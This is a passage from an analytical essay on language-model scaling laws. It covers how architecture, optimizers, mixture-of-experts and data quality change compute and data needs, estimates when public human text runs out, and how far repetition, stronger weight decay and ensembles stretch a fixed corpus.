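That factor, however, is extrapolated to a 2023 budget more than 60,000 times larger than the largest of these runs, which took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations by the 6ND rule. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all algorithmic changes up to 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold, and they tested how much this depends on the gap between the exponents. If the loss at 10¹⁶ operations stays as measured, the total falls to 485-fold when the gap is a quarter smaller and rises to 35,860-fold when it is a quarter larger. They also found very little published work on how to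 scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. They scaled their LSTMs only in width, although a two-layer version did worse.

*Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) gives a reason to expect the difference to grow with scale. An LSTM has to process a sequence in order, which wastes the parallel hardware used for training. The training signal also fades as it travels back through the sequence, so the network learns little from connections between distant words, and the summary it carries forward has a fixed size however long the text is. Attention, which lets each token in a transformer draw directly on earlier ones, removes these obstacles. The essay argues that such bottlenecks start as small inefficiencies that compound with scale, as the effect of a poor scaling exponent would, and are seldom absolute limits.

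### Optimizers and the measurement of progress

Changing the optimizer seems to have a smaller and steadier effect. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with Adam, the usual optimizer, and with stochastic gradient descent, which is older and simpler and doesn't adapt the size of each update to each parameter as Adam does. Adam reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the scaling exponents were nearly the same. But a method with a good exponent can still be useless for large runs if training breaks down. They found stochastic gradient descent unstable, and almost impossible to use when each update drew on more than 128 text samples.

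Most of the other changes they tested one at a time also saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the step from LSTM to transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement in small models, but making all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Estimates of progress that multiply the gains from separate papers may therefore be much too high.

A better split between parameters and tokens can also give an advantage that grows with scale, without changing any of the equation's five constants. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much more compute a developer would have needed by following Kaplan's advice, assuming the printed Chinchilla equation is correct. The developer would have needed almost no extra compute at 10¹⁹ operations, but 3.7 times the necessary compute at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 times at 10²⁴. The printed constants make extra text look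 more valuable at these scales than the 2024 refit does, so the true excess was probably smaller. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the better split and the move away from LSTMs together account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

Much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may be a few inventions that help more as compute budgets grow. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that all use the same recipe and have a constant twofold advantage over a standard transformer. The series appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with standard transformers. A forecaster who extends the 63% rate is assuming either that someone will keep finding methods with better scaling exponents or that budgets will keep growing.

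### Mixture-of-experts models

The standard transformers that DeepMind studied use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of the network into many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It has two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number active for any one token. Training compute is about six times the active parameters times the tokens, so a developer can add experts with almost no increase in training compute.

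Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, varied the sparsity of mixture-of-experts models, meaning the share of experts that stay idle for each token, from zero to 98%. At each level of sparsity, they looked for the model size with the lowest loss, using compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations. As sparsity rose, the best total number of parameters went up, the best number of active parameters (those used for each token) went down, and the loss fell at every budget. With fewer active parameters, the same compute can process more tokens, so the best number of tokens per active parameter rises. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same three trends in its own tests at five budgets, and *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) also found that the best ratio depends on the number of experts.

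How far the ratio rises is less clear. A common claim is that it triples when one expert in eight is active and rises sixfold when one in thirty-two is. People have read these figures off charts by Abnar and colleagues, who state in the text only that the ratio rises. At a fixed budget, tokens grow as the square root of the ratio, so the claim implies 1.7 to 2.4 times as much text. Llama 3 405B trained on about 16 trillion tokens, and a sparse model with the same compute would need about 38 trillion at the upper figure. No published measurements confirm this so far above 10²¹ operations. A study of models trained on both images and text, included in a survey of published results by Czech and colleagues, also suggests that sparse models need more data as compute grows. For a thousandfold rise in compute, its exponents imply 93 times as many tokens for the sparse models and 26 times as many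 for the standard ones.

With this architecture, a compute multiplier does not necessarily reduce the amount of text needed. Suppose the compute-optimal ratio rises sixfold and the compute needed for a given loss falls by half, the saving Gundlach and colleagues take from earlier studies. The sparse model then needs 1.7 times as many tokens as the standard one to reach the same loss. If the compute instead falls sixfold, the two need the same number. A developer with plenty of chips and little text has much less reason to use the sparse model's compute-optimal ratio than one with plenty of text and few chips.

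A mixture-of-experts architecture also makes "20 tokens per parameter" ambiguous. If one expert in 32 is active and the ratio of tokens to active parameters rises sixfold, the figure becomes 120 tokens per active parameter but fewer than 4 per total parameter, ignoring parameters outside the experts.

Researchers have disagreed about whether the benefit of sparsity persists at larger scales. According to Abnar and colleagues, one early study found that it shrank as models grew, and a later one traced this to training every model on the same number of tokens. In their own runs, the benefit did not shrink as the compute budget rose. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines in theory when adding experts changes mainly the constants in the scaling law and not the exponents. The savings in operations don't account for the memory needed to store idle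 experts or the data moved between chips. On reading-comprehension tests, sparse models did worse than standard models with the same loss.

### What the text contributes

Two laboratories using the same architecture can find different scaling laws because they train on different text. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, repeated the valley method on three text datasets. The exponents below come from the survey by Czech and colleagues, and the last column shows what they imply for a thousandfold increase in compute.

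| Collection | Exponent on model size | Exponent on tokens | Growth in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, early | 0.450 | 0.550 | 45-fold |
| DeepSeek, later | 0.524 | 0.476 | 27-fold |
| OpenWebText2 | 0.578 | 0.422 | 18-fold |

According to Abnar and colleagues, DeepSeek concluded that better data lets a developer scale more efficiently and put more of a budget into model size. If so, improving a dataset slows the growth in demand for tokens. The differences between studies are large enough to make this uncertain. For OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, the survey lists DeepSeek's model-size exponent of 0.578 alongside Kaplan's 0.73. That gap reflects the methods used, and it is wider than the whole range across DeepSeek's three datasets.

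Outside ordinary text, the best split varies more. These are some of the survey's other entries:

| Data | Model or training task | Exponent on model size | Exponent on tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein sequences | Filling in hidden parts | 0.776 | 0.230 |
| Protein sequences | Predicting the next part | 0.578 | 0.422 |
| Web text | Transformer | 0.458 | 0.542 |
| Web text | Recurrent alternative | 0.554 | 0.446 |
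| Text within a mixed dataset | Language part | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Images within a mixed dataset | Vision part | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The two protein rows come from one study and differ mainly in the training task, so the task matters as well as the data. Some entries in the survey are unreliable. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two exponents should add up to 1, but for models that learned to play the Atari game Breakout they add up to 1.20. Most of the studies also used the valley method, which has the fitting problems that Czech and colleagues identified.

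These numbers describe only how to divide a budget, which depends on the ratio of α to β. A recipe with both exponents at 0.2 has the same even split as one with both at 0.5, but halving the data term would take 32 times as many tokens with the first and 4 times as many with the second. So even a wide survey of splits can't show whether some kinds of data need far fewer tokens than others.

Patel and Han measured how much compute newer data and newer model recipes save. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of text and a published model recipe, from GPT-2's in 2019 to OLMo 2's in 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. They could not compare losses across different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Newer data gave the same score with 12.0 times less compute, and newer recipes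 with 3.7 times less. The two gains were largely independent of each other, since adding a data effect to a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores.

If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, most of it from better text. But Patel and Han doubt that the result carries over to large models. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a great deal, while a large one may be able to absorb poor text along with the good. Strict filtering also leaves a smaller collection, which a large run would have to repeat dozens of times. They also think the figure of 3.7 understates the value of the work on models, because much of that work made very large runs possible, which a test at 10¹⁹ operations can't measure. Their scores are noisier than losses would be, and they did not study synthetic data.

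Larger experiments suggest the effect could be smaller. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, though a tenfold gain was claimed for the newest. Test scores may also overstate the gains from some recent collections. Developers built these with filters trained to select data that raises a model's performance, and models trained on that data will do especially well on tests like the ones that guided the filter.

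Better curation lowers the number of training tokens needed for a given score, but it doesn't lower the amount of raw text needed by the same factor. A filter that keeps the best tenth of web text, for example, requires ten tokens of raw text for every token it keeps.

### Are the exponents universal?

Some researchers think that the exponents will hardly change, whatever developers do. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents follow from general features of today's models, while architecture and data affect mainly the coefficients. They propose this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that it needs more testing. It rests on three mechanisms:

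- A language model uses a function called softmax to turn its raw scores into probabilities. As the probabilities approach their targets, the corrections become weaker, and the loss due to incomplete training falls with the cube root of training time. When each step uses new text, it falls with the cube root of the number of tokens.
- A model represents more features than its internal vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. The resulting error is inversely proportional to the width of the network.
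- The layers make similar small corrections, and their errors partly average out. This error is inversely proportional to the number of layers.

The number of parameters is roughly proportional to the width squared times the depth. If width and depth grow together, parameters grow as the cube of either, so the two size-related errors fall with the cube root of N. The loss is then

L = c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3) + E

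where c_N and c_D are coefficients in the places of A and B. Both exponents are one third, so the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget and equals (c_D/c_N)³. Since N and D each grow as the square root of compute, the excess loss falls as compute to the power one sixth, or 0.167.

Even if all of this is right, it sets no minimum on data. With fixed exponents, a developer who keeps to one recipe needs eight times as many tokens to halve the data term. But a new recipe that halves c_D reaches the same data term with an eighth of the tokens, and the theory sets no lower limit on c_D. The optimal ratio is just as sensitive to the coefficients, since it doubles when c_D rises 26% relative to c_N. Liu and Gore draw a similar conclusion and recommend that researchers study the coefficients. They also hope this work will lead to model types with better exponents.

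Liu and Gore checked the theory against three families of models: Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer. In each case they set the exponents to the predicted values, fitted only the coefficients and found good agreement, after leaving out Chinchilla runs with very little training data. This shows that the data are compatible with an exponent of one third, but it is weaker evidence against other values, since quite different constants can fit such runs about equally well. Liu and Gore count both published values of β for Chinchilla, 0.28 and 0.37, as close to one third, although they imply very different data requirements.

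The compute exponents fit the predicted 0.167 less well. DeepMind's printed constants imply 0.154 and the refit implies 0.178, which are both close. But Gundlach and colleagues found 0.093 for their modern transformers, and they cite another team that found 0.092 to 0.106 with the same tokenizer and slightly different text. Liu and Gore could answer that their formula holds only for large, well-trained models, and that Gundlach and colleagues trained tiny ones. That answer would also weaken the LSTM result as evidence against universality, since it comes from equally small runs.

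Direct comparisons of architectures provide a second argument for universality. The paper that introduced Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that processes text recurrently but can train in parallel, plots loss against compute for seven designs. Among five of them (an older and a newer transformer, Mamba, and two other alternatives called Hyena and RWKV), the worst needs only about six times as much compute as the best to reach the same loss. The curves seldom cross, as one would expect if the designs differed by constant multipliers. Gundlach and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found little change in exponents between architectures or optimizers, though a study of speech models matched their own finding that transformers scale better than LSTMs.

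The designs in the Mamba comparison were all serious competitors for the same job, and each was the product of years of work on what makes networks scale. Researchers seldom train a design at many sizes if it does badly at the first few. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* describes clean scaling laws as appearing only after developers have removed the main bottlenecks, so the designs with published laws are those whose main bottlenecks are already gone. This selection would produce similar curves whether or not the exponents are universal.

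Selection can hide better designs as well as worse ones. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a recipe with a higher exponent may start out behind the transformer and overtake it only at a scale its inventors can't afford. Nobody would then have recorded its scaling law. The published comparisons suggest that the next few transformer-like recipes will differ by modest multipliers, but they contain no information about how much data or compute a very different kind of learner would need.

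## How much human text exists and when the equation says it runs out

The equation gives the demand for text, but predicting when text will run out also requires an estimate of the supply. The best-known estimate comes from the heavily revised 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?*. Epoch AI summarizes the result as a stock of about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gives an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for the year in which a single training run will use the whole stock. Epoch AI seems not to have revised its estimate of the stock since, so these figures are a forecast from 2024.

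### From web pages to usable tokens

The researchers first estimated the number of pages in Google's index. They measured how often each of 100 words occurs in a large sample of web text and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The estimates from the 100 words varied widely, with a median of 250 billion. The researchers then converted pages into tokens and adjusted for quality and repetition.

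| Step | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the index | 250 billion | 100 billion to 1,200 billion |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Raw tokens | 510 trillion | 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion |
| Share good enough for training | – | 10% to 40% |
| Gain from repeated passes | – | 3 to 5 times |
| Effective stock | 300 trillion | 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion |

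Multiplying the first three central values gives about 440 trillion raw tokens. The paper's 510 trillion comes from a simulation that lets each value vary over its range.

The quality adjustment is based on experiments in which developers filtered web text and tested the resulting models. In one, keeping only a tenth of the raw text gave the best results. The repetition adjustment is based on experiments in which the maximum gain from training repeatedly on the same text was estimated at 3 to 15 times. The researchers capped it at 5 because the higher gains would take an impractical number of passes.

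As a check, they also estimated how much text internet users produce. That method gave 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including the parts that search engines don't reach, so that figure is an upper bound on the raw stock.

The 2022 version of the paper estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it up by 2024. Training sets did pass 10 trillion tokens that year, when Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. But by then researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could outperform collections of books and scientific papers, which raised the estimated stock about fivefold. The discovery that models can train on the same text more than once without much harm raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. Hardly any of this increase came from new writing. The usable stock and the demand for text therefore both depend on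 the training recipe, and a better recipe can increase the stock while reducing the demand.

The 300 trillion tokens already include the gain from repetition. Four passes over a text are worth nearly four times as much fresh text, but multiplying 300 trillion by four would count that gain twice. The correct starting point is the amount of unique text, which is 300 trillion divided by 3 to 5, or 60 to 100 trillion tokens.

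### Working out the date

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on D tokens has N = D/20 parameters, so the training compute, 6ND, becomes 0.3 × D². A run on 300 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. *Will we run out of data?* gives 5 × 10²⁸, because it projects that the effective stock will be closer to 400 trillion tokens by the time a run can use all of it.

The largest training run with a known size is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run that used the whole stock would need 54 times as much compute as Grok 4. At fivefold annual growth, training runs would reach that size two and a half years after Grok 4, at the start of 2028. The paper's median is also 2028, although it averages two projections of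 demand, one based on past dataset growth and the other on expected compute growth.

The next table repeats the calculation for other ratios and for the two ends of the interval. Each cell gives the amount of compute at which one run would use the whole stock and the date when the largest run would reach that amount.

| Tokens per parameter | Stock of 100 trillion | Stock of 300 trillion | Stock of 1,000 trillion |
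|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 × 10²⁷, 2026 | 2.7 × 10²⁸, start of 2028 | 3 × 10²⁹, 2029 |
| 100 | 6 × 10²⁶, 2025 | 5.4 × 10²⁷, start of 2027 | 6 × 10²⁸, 2028 |
| 2,000 | 3 × 10²⁵, 2023 | 2.7 × 10²⁶, 2025 | 3 × 10²⁷, 2026 |

A tenfold difference in the stock moves the date by less than three years. Fivefold overtraining, the middle row, brings it forward by one year, which matches the paper's result. With the overtraining in the bottom row, a stock of 300 trillion tokens would have run out in 2025, but that much overtraining is typical of small models, not of the largest runs. According to the paper, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was overtrained by a factor of nearly 100 and the 70-billion-parameter version by a factor of about 10.

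All these dates assume that compute keeps growing at the same rate, but its growth has not been steady. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. One of its researchers estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy at least 200,000 chips, and that OpenAI could not responsibly have committed enough of its chips for so long. A run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations would need more than five million of those chips for just as long. Chips are getting faster, but developers could still run short of compute before they run short of text, which would delay the date when text runs out.

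### The training sets developers have disclosed

Another way to estimate the date is to leave out compute and look at how much text developers use. These are some of the largest training sets in Epoch AI's list:

| Model | Published | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 trillion |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 trillion |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 trillion |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
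| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion |

The list also gives 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that number appears to be calculated from an estimate of the model's compute. The newest entries are from August 2025, so the list doesn't show whether the growth continued into 2026.

Qwen3's training set of 36 trillion tokens is about an eighth of the effective stock of 300 trillion. If the largest training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the historical rate in the 2024 paper, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in the autumn of 2027. At the 3.7-fold rate that Epoch AI now gives, they would reach it around the end of 2026. If Alibaba trained Qwen3 without repeated or generated text, its training set is already between a third and three fifths the size of the stock of unique text behind the estimate.

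Qwen3 also shows that the equation only loosely predicts how much text a developer uses. This mixture-of-experts model has 22 billion active parameters and trained on about 1,600 tokens for each. The run took only 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a hundredth of Grok 4's total. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run with that much compute would use 4 trillion tokens, but Alibaba used nine times as many. The largest disclosed training set therefore comes from a fairly small run, and a forecast that derives demand for text from the compute of the largest run misses overtrained models like this one.

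### Text and other data outside the estimate

The 300 trillion tokens cover only public text. *Will we run out of data?* estimates that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold on the order of one quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens, and messaging apps about another quadrillion. The platform figure is accurate only to within a factor of ten. The messaging figure is based on 100 billion messages a day at 5.66 words each, which the paper converts to 4.5 tokens. At the paper's own rate of 0.8 words per token, each message would be 7.1 tokens, so the messaging stock is probably larger than stated.

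Adding all this text would delay the date by only about a year and a half, because demand grows 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, doubling the stock delays it by less than ten months. The researchers also doubt that developers could use much of the text. Training on private messages would be a grave breach of privacy, social media posts are probably lower in quality than web text, and the platforms belong to competing companies.

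The paper estimates that images hold the equivalent of 300 trillion text tokens and video the equivalent of 1,350 trillion. Both figures count an image, or a second of video, as 30 tokens. This is a compromise between one estimate of about three tokens per image and the hundreds that image-processing models often use, so the true figures could be ten times lower or higher. The supply of video could also grow much faster than the supply of text, which is nearly fixed. If all the camera sensors made in 2020 recorded continuously for a year, they would produce a thousand times the existing stock of online video. Token counts don't measure how much a model would learn about language or reasoning from such footage.

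Other omissions make the stock smaller. Google's index includes pages that a developer may be unable or forbidden to copy. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* describes publishers blocking AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and trying to damage models that use their work. A developer who relied on Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open datasets, would start with about 130 trillion raw tokens and have 13 to 52 trillion unique tokens after filtering. Qwen3's 36 trillion falls within that range, so such a developer may already be close to the limit.

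The total also covers all languages, some of which have far less text than others. According to Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, Chinese makes up just 1.3% of web content, and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If the same share applied to tokens, the public web would hold fewer than 7 trillion raw tokens of Chinese, and at most 2.7 trillion after filtering. A shortage of Chinese text need not hold back a model that learns mostly from other languages, but it limits what the model can learn from text that exists only in Chinese.

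### Pages written by AI

The 2024 estimate counts human-written text, but the web holds a growing amount of text from language models. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program on 10,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl's July 2026 collection and found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of them. The share in 2026 was about 9% on .com addresses, 5% on .org, and about 1% on .edu and .gov.

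Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%. This figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random sample. But Pew Research Center, which carried out the study, notes that Dolezal and colleagues (2026) also found 35% for new websites, using a different archive and method. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably written by people, but this error is small compared with the increase since then.

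The change has little effect on the exhaustion date so far. Removing a tenth of the stock brings the date forward by about six weeks if training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, so developers can still get older pages that no chatbot could have written. The effect on new text is larger. The 2024 paper assumed that the web's text grows by between 0% and 10% a year, but if a third of new pages come largely from language models, human writing grows more slowly than the number of pages. Developers who want only human text also have to filter recent pages with detectors that misjudge some of them.

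### Claims that the data has already run out

Some prominent figures in the industry say the shortage has arrived. In a 2025 livestream quoted by TRT World, Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said that AI training had "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" in 2024. OpenMined reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said the world has reached "peak data". In 2026 Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London, told Live Science that some experts expected high-quality human data to run out by the end of that year.

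Taken literally, Musk's claim doesn't fit the public figures. The largest training sets disclosed in 2024 held about 18 trillion tokens, while the estimated stock of usable unique text was at least three times as large. xAI may have collected more than other developers disclosed, but Musk gave no numbers. His claim is more plausible if he meant only the best text, such as books, scientific papers and well-edited reference works, which is close to what Epoch AI's 2022 forecast counted. Sutskever's phrase is a weaker claim than Musk's, because the supply of public text can stop growing long before developers have used it all. A nearly fixed supply is still enough to stop them from multiplying their training sets every year, as they had been doing.

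OpenMined disagrees and estimates that AI has used less than 0.01% of the world's data. The organization builds networks for sharing private data, so it has an interest in the answer. The estimate covers data of every kind, including records from hospitals, laboratories and wearable devices, so it can't be compared with a stock of text. OpenMined mainly argues that companies need such records to build useful products for particular fields, which could be true even if general text for pretraining were running out.

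OpenMined's figures for chatbot use are more relevant, because prompts are new human writing that the 2024 estimate left out. ChatGPT users send about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If a prompt averages 50 tokens, that comes to about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than Qwen3's training set. How much of this a developer could use depends on what users permit and how many prompts contain anything that isn't already on the web.

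## How much more a fixed corpus yields when compute is plentiful

The Chinchilla equation treats every training token as new. A developer who has no new text left but still has compute can train on the same text again, have a model rewrite it, or train several models on it and average their predictions. Each of these can lower the loss without new human writing. The equation's data requirement is therefore too high for a developer with spare compute, by an amount that seems to depend on how much text the developer already has.

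### Effective data

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed an influential correction in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), after experiments with models of up to 9 billion parameters and as many as 900 billion training tokens. They kept the form of the Chinchilla equation but replaced training tokens with effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would help as much. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, write the definition as

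D_eff = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant. The value of a further pass shrinks as e^(−R/R*), so the first few repeats add almost as much as new text would, and later ones add very little. Effective data never exceeds (1 + R*)U, however many passes the developer makes.

If R* is 15, four passes over a corpus are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, sixteen passes to 10.5 times as much, and forty to 14.9 times, close to the ceiling of 16. Muennighoff's finding that four passes are almost as good as fresh text became a common rule of thumb.

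A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorize it, and its loss on other text rises. The formula can't represent this overfitting because effective data only grows. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that Muennighoff's team acknowledged the problem and left most of the overfitted runs out of the fit.

### Unlimited compute on 200 million tokens

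Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss can go when the amount of training text is fixed but compute is unlimited. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text, about 150 million words, and measured the loss on text the models had not seen.

They began with the standard recipe and a 300-million-parameter model. More passes over the data lowered the loss at first and then raised it. Larger models barely helped. Even with the learning rate and number of passes tuned for each size, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one. The best loss they reached this way was 3.75.

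The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly toward zero at every update and makes memorizing harder. Developers usually set it to 0.1. The best values here were 0.8 for the smallest model, with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for the two largest, more than 30 times the usual setting. With this change, and 8 to 16 passes over the text, larger models always did better. The losses followed

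L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of parameters. Doubling the model's size roughly halves the excess over 3.43, whereas halving Chinchilla's parameter term takes a model about seven times as large. The figure of 3.43 is an estimate of what an infinitely large model would reach on this text. Repeating the experiment with different random starting points moved it by at most 0.02.

An ensemble can reach a lower loss than a single model. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, with different random starts and data orders, and averaged their raw scores for the next token. The excess loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of models. Three models of 300 million parameters each together reached a lower loss than the 3.43 that a single infinitely large model would reach. An unlimited number would reach 3.34, or 3.27 if each made more passes over the text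 with less weight decay. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that may explain this. It holds that a text often contains several clues to the same answer, and that a single model tends to rely on only some of them, while independently trained models learn different ones.

| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Text the standard recipe would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with passes and size tuned | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
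| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Ensemble, unlimited size and number of models | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The last two losses are extrapolated, the final one twice, first in the number of models and then in their size. The savings from models the team trained are smaller, at 2.09-fold for a single 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3.75-fold for an ensemble of five. If each member of the ensemble makes 16 passes over the text, as the team's rule for ensembles suggests, the five together take about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, some 11,000 times as many as a compute-optimal single pass over the same text.

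An ensemble of eight models also takes eight times as much compute to run as one, but distillation can avoid most of this compute by training a new model on the output of an existing one. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of the same size. It kept 83% of the ensemble's gain.

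The lower losses came with higher test scores. On three sets of fairly easy science and common-sense questions, the best ensemble scored about 9% higher on average than the best model trained without strong weight decay.

The largest saving came from mathematics text. Kim and colleagues further trained Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters that had finished general pretraining, on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token mathematics collection. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests.

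| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.25% |
| 4 billion tokens, default settings | 30.59% |
| Same text, smaller batches | 34.48% |
| Same text, smaller batches, repeated passes | 35.82% |
| Same text, eight such models together | 40.58% |
| 73 billion tokens, default settings | 39.23% |

The team counts this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. But the model trained on the full collection used default settings, and better settings alone raised the score on the small sample by about five points. A well-tuned run on all 73 billion tokens would probably score higher than 39.23%, which would make the saving smaller. The experiment also tested adding a specialty to a model already trained on the language, so it doesn't show that pretraining as a whole could use 17.5 times less text.

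### The Compute-Data law

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how the value of reused text changes with scale. Their Compute-Data law adds one quantity to the Chinchilla equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD')^β

D now counts only fresh tokens, and D' counts derived tokens, which are repeats of the fresh text or a model's paraphrases of it. The effectiveness η is the average value of a derived token relative to a fresh one, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (just as good). When D' is zero, the equation reduces to the Chinchilla equation.

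Qin and colleagues found that η falls as D' grows, in a way that puts a ceiling on effective data. If r is the ratio of derived to fresh tokens, then

η = (R*/r) · (1 − e^(−r/R*))

This is Muennighoff's formula in another notation, with r as the number of extra passes. The new part is that R* is no longer constant:

R* = K · (D/N)^ρ · N^σ

The team fitted the law to 341 runs with models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, up to 30 billion fresh tokens and up to 120 billion derived tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.35, A = 205, α = 0.283, B = 16,597 and β = 0.435. For repetition, they are ln K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41.

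The largest model tested has 600 million parameters, so 20 fresh tokens per parameter comes to 12 billion tokens. The logarithm of R* is then 10.93 − 0.42 · ln(20) − 0.41 · ln(600 million) = 1.38, so R* is about 4.0. Unlimited repetition would make the 12 billion tokens worth about 60 billion fresh ones.

| Training text | Effective tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens, one pass | 12 billion | 2.71 |
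| 12 billion tokens, four passes | 37 billion | 2.44 |
| 12 billion tokens, unlimited passes | 60 billion | 2.36 |
| 48 billion fresh tokens, one pass | 48 billion | 2.40 |

Training on a corpus for four passes gives most of the benefit of training once on four times as much fresh text. At this scale, with enough passes, repeating the corpus even does slightly better than a single pass over the fourfold larger fresh text.

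The advantage shrinks as models and datasets grow. The next table holds the ratio at 20 fresh tokens per parameter and gives the value of the text as a multiple of its value in one pass. The last two rows are extrapolations to models about 12 and 117 times larger than any in the experiments.

| Parameters | Fresh tokens | Four passes | Unlimited passes | Unlimited paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
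| 100 million | 2 billion | 3.5 | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 3.1 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.03 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.00 |

If the extrapolation holds, repeating Chinchilla's text indefinitely would help a model of Chinchilla's size only as much as adding about 60% more new text. Qin and colleagues conclude that the four-pass rule suits only models of around 3 billion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio, and that larger models should make fewer passes. Under Muennighoff's law, with a constant R* of 15, four passes would still be worth 3.7 passes of new text in every row. Some of the experiments behind Muennighoff's law used models well above 600 million parameters, so the extrapolated rows need a direct test before anyone relies on them.

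The ceiling for repetition seems to fall with the amount of text, although Qin and colleagues describe it as falling with model size. The powers of N in the formula almost cancel, leaving R* proportional to D to the power −0.42 and N to the power 0.01. A larger model has a lower ceiling here only because it comes with more text. The margins of error on ρ and σ are wide, so this cancellation may be an accident of the fit. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) comes close to the opposite result. It recommends fewer passes for larger models when the amount of unique text is fixed, and finds that the best number of passes barely changes when text grows along with the model. Part of the disagreement may arise because the best number of passes depends on when overfitting starts, while R* measures how much value repetition can add.

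The law is also only modestly accurate. When Qin and colleagues fitted it to their two smallest models and used it to predict the loss of the others, the typical error was about 8%. For the 600-million-parameter example, that is about 0.2, not much less than the whole gain from making four passes instead of one. The constants also depend on which runs the fit includes. Dropping the 15 runs that fitted worst, all of them small, raised β from 0.30 to 0.44. That change reduces the increase in effective data needed to halve the data term from about tenfold to about fivefold.

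### Whether the saving persists with more text

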